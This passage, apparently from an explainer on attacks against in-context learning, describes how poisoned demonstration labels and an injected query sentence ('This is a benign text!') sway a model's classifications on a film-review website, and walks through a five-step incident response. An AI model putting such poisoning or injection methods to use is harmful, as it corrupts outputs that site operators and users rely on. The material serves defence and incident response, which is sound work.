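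Defences against poisoning, in turn, do not stop attacks in the query. If a user adds "This is a benign text!" to a harmful query, the sentence appears in all nine of the website's prompts and can change every vote. Cleaning the pool would not help, because the added sentence is in the query. A website that accepts text from the public therefore needs defences for both the pool and the query.

He and colleagues also combined their correctly labelled demonstrations of false statements with a warning to the model to protect against such queries. In sentiment analysis, this reduced the success of the false-statement attack by 97.2%. Their combined defences typically lowered accuracy by less than 5%. The extra demonstrations also need protection, since an attacker who changed their labels would teach the model to treat the false statements as true.

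### A response to one corrupted entry

Suppose the film website keeps a pool of 1,000 labelled reviews and adds the five most similar ones to each query. On Monday, an outsider uses an employee's stolen password to change the label of "Dull from the first scene to the last" to positive. On Thursday, an editor notices that the website has classified a scathing review as positive, and finds the false label among the examples in the prompt. The website could respond as follows.

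1. The operators block further changes to the pool and go back to Sunday's version. This takes effect with the next prompt. They leave the model alone, after confirming that its weights match the stored copy.

2. They look up who made the change and what else that account has changed. If it also edited 11 other reviews, they set all 12 aside until someone has checked them, including any whose labels look right. They also cancel the stolen password.

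3. They search the prompt log for every query answered with one of the 12 reviews since Monday. If there are 400 such queries out of 50,000, they run those 400 again with the clean pool, compare the answers and correct the ones that have changed.

4. They check whether the website or an agent has saved any of the wrong answers, and delete those copies too. Only if a developer has fine-tuned a model on the answers does the usual response to poisoning apply, which is to retrain without the bad data or return to an earlier model.

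5. Before they allow changes again, they test the pool with ordinary reviews and with reviews similar to the 12 altered ones. They also rank the remaining examples by self-influence and have a person check those at the top of the list, in case the outsider used a second account.

The third step works only if the website was already logging its prompts when the attack began. With only the current pool, the operators would not know which answers the false reviews had influenced and would have to run all 50,000 queries again.
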